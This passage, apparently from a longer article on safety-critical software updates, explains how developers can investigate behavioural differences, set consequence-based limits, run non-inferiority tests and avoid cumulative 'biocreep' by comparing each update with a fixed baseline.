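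Engineers can investigate every difference by group rather than one at a time. If they can sort the 2,000 cases into 40 groups with similar conditions and a likely common cause, they could examine five from each group in 50 hours. The five should include the case with the smallest remaining margin, since a random five would probably miss it. Research on churn shows that developers can also train new models to behave more like the old one, with some loss of accuracy.

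Urgent fixes are delayed partly because developers bundle them with other changes. A developer who ships a fix on its own, instead of with a newly retrained model, has far fewer differences to explain. Restoring an earlier version may be even quicker, as with the A320, if that version is available and does not bring back a worse problem.

An explained difference can still be dangerous, as Tesla's rolling stops were. Explanation is still valuable because it lets engineers predict what the software will do outside the tested scenarios. If they know that a detector needs an extra camera frame in glare, they can work out where else that matters, which they could not do from seeing ten late stops alone.

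#### Applying a size threshold

A fixed threshold ignores the safety margin, which determined whether the same tenth-of-a-second delay caused a collision in the earlier braking example.

A stronger argument for thresholds than convenience is that engineers cannot easily argue their way around a limit set in advance. Near a release date, they can usually think of a reason why a particular difference will not matter. A threshold also helps filter out the many differences that come from simulation noise rather than from the software.

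A limit that varies with the scenario keeps both advantages. A developer might require investigation whenever an update removes more than a fifth of the remaining margin or leaves less than half a metre. These limits are still numbers fixed in advance, but they depend on the consequences of a change. A simple threshold on the size of a behavioural difference is still useful for filtering out noise, if the developer sets it from repeated runs of one version rather than by guessing what is important.

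#### Judging by consequence

This policy depends on knowing the consequences, and the accidents described earlier happened largely because people did not know them. Boeing's rating for MCAS relied on a limit that the design had since exceeded. A simulated margin may be wrong or may measure the wrong thing, and an assessor may overlook a way for a difference to cause harm.

If nobody can put a limit on what a difference might do, the assessor can assume the worst credible outcome, rather than no effect, until evidence rules it out. EASA did this when it ordered the A320 software removed before anyone had fully explained the fault. Applying this rule to every unexplained difference would again require assessors to investigate everything. The rule is more practical for differences that can reach the brakes, steering or flight controls without passing through an independent safeguard.

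Developers can also check their judgements by investigating a random sample of the differences they dismissed. If none of 300 is dangerous, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the dismissed differences are. If they dismissed 10,000, nearly 100 could still be dangerous, so the audit measures how reliably developers dismiss differences but does not prove that any release is safe. Unlike accident investigations, it would also count the harmless differences.

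### Fixing a tolerable loss in advance

Any policy that doesn't require perfection has to tolerate some loss, and medical researchers have a method for deciding how much. A *non-inferiority* trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by less than a limit the researchers set before they see the results. They may accept a small loss because the new treatment has another benefit, such as fewer side effects. For software, the benefit might be a fix for a different fault.

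If d is the average loss from the reference version to the updated version, and Δ is the largest tolerable loss, the updated version passes when

upper confidence limit for d < Δ

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof in an ordinary test for a difference, because the developer must show that any loss of safety is tolerably small. Suppose a developer runs 50 pairs of simulated stops. The updated taxi stops 0.2 metres closer to the pedestrian on average, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1.4 metres. An ordinary test finds no significant difference, so the developer might release the update. But the upper 95% limit for the lost distance is 0.53 metres, so the update fails the non-inferiority test if the tolerable loss is half a metre. With 100 pairs and the same average and spread, the upper limit would be 0.43 metres and the update would pass. Too little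 testing can therefore make an update fail a non-inferiority test, while making it easier to pass an ordinary one.

The choice of Δ is a judgement about consequences and cannot be derived from statistics. Half a metre may be reasonable where cars usually stop with eight metres to spare, but reckless where they stop with one. An average loss of 0.2 metres can also hide a loss of two metres in one scenario out of ten and none in the others. The developer therefore needs separate limits for different kinds of scenario, and some behaviours, such as driving past a stopped school bus, may deserve no allowance.

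Non-inferiority tests are still limited by how rare crashes are. By the earlier crash-count calculation, ruling out a 10% increase in the crash rate would take more than a billion miles with each version, even if the two were equally safe. So in practice, developers have to set their limits on simulated margins or near misses.

### How small allowances add up

Small increases in crash rate can compound from one update to the next, as the losses of margin did in the earlier five-update example. Suppose a developer releases an update every week, compares each version only with the one before, and accepts any update that raises the crash rate by no more than 2%. If every update used the full allowance, the crash rate after a year would be 2.8 times as high, even though every update had passed. Medical researchers call the equivalent problem *biocreep*, in which each new drug is slightly worse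 than the one it was compared with.

That is the worst case. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower the rate by 2%, the total change after a year would typically be about 14% in either direction. But updates may not vary so evenly, because passengers notice hesitant driving every day but almost never notice when the car leaves half a metre less margin. A developer who responds to complaints therefore has a steady reason to use the allowance. Testing errors can make the drift worse. If a test wrongly passes 5% of updates that are exactly at the limit, there is a 64% chance that it will pass at least one of 20 such updates in a row.

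The usual remedy is to compare each new version with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor. The baseline could be the version that a regulator approved, as under UN Regulation 156, or the safest version so far. All updates then share one total allowance. If earlier updates have used 8% of a permitted 10% increase, the next can use only about 2%, unless another change reverses some of the increase. The developer has to compare each version with the baseline directly, because adding up past estimates also accumulates their errors. If each of 25 comparisons is uncertain by 0.2 metres and the errors are independent, their sum is uncertain by about a metre.

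An anchor can become obsolete if the old software won't run on a new vehicle, or if traffic changes so much that the software's past record is of little use. A developer can keep the anchor's measured margins in a fixed set of scenarios and add new scenarios over time, while checking that the old ones are still demanding, as Hauer and colleagues advise. Written limits in metres or seconds stay usable longer than any software version, but they don't cover requirements that nobody has written down.
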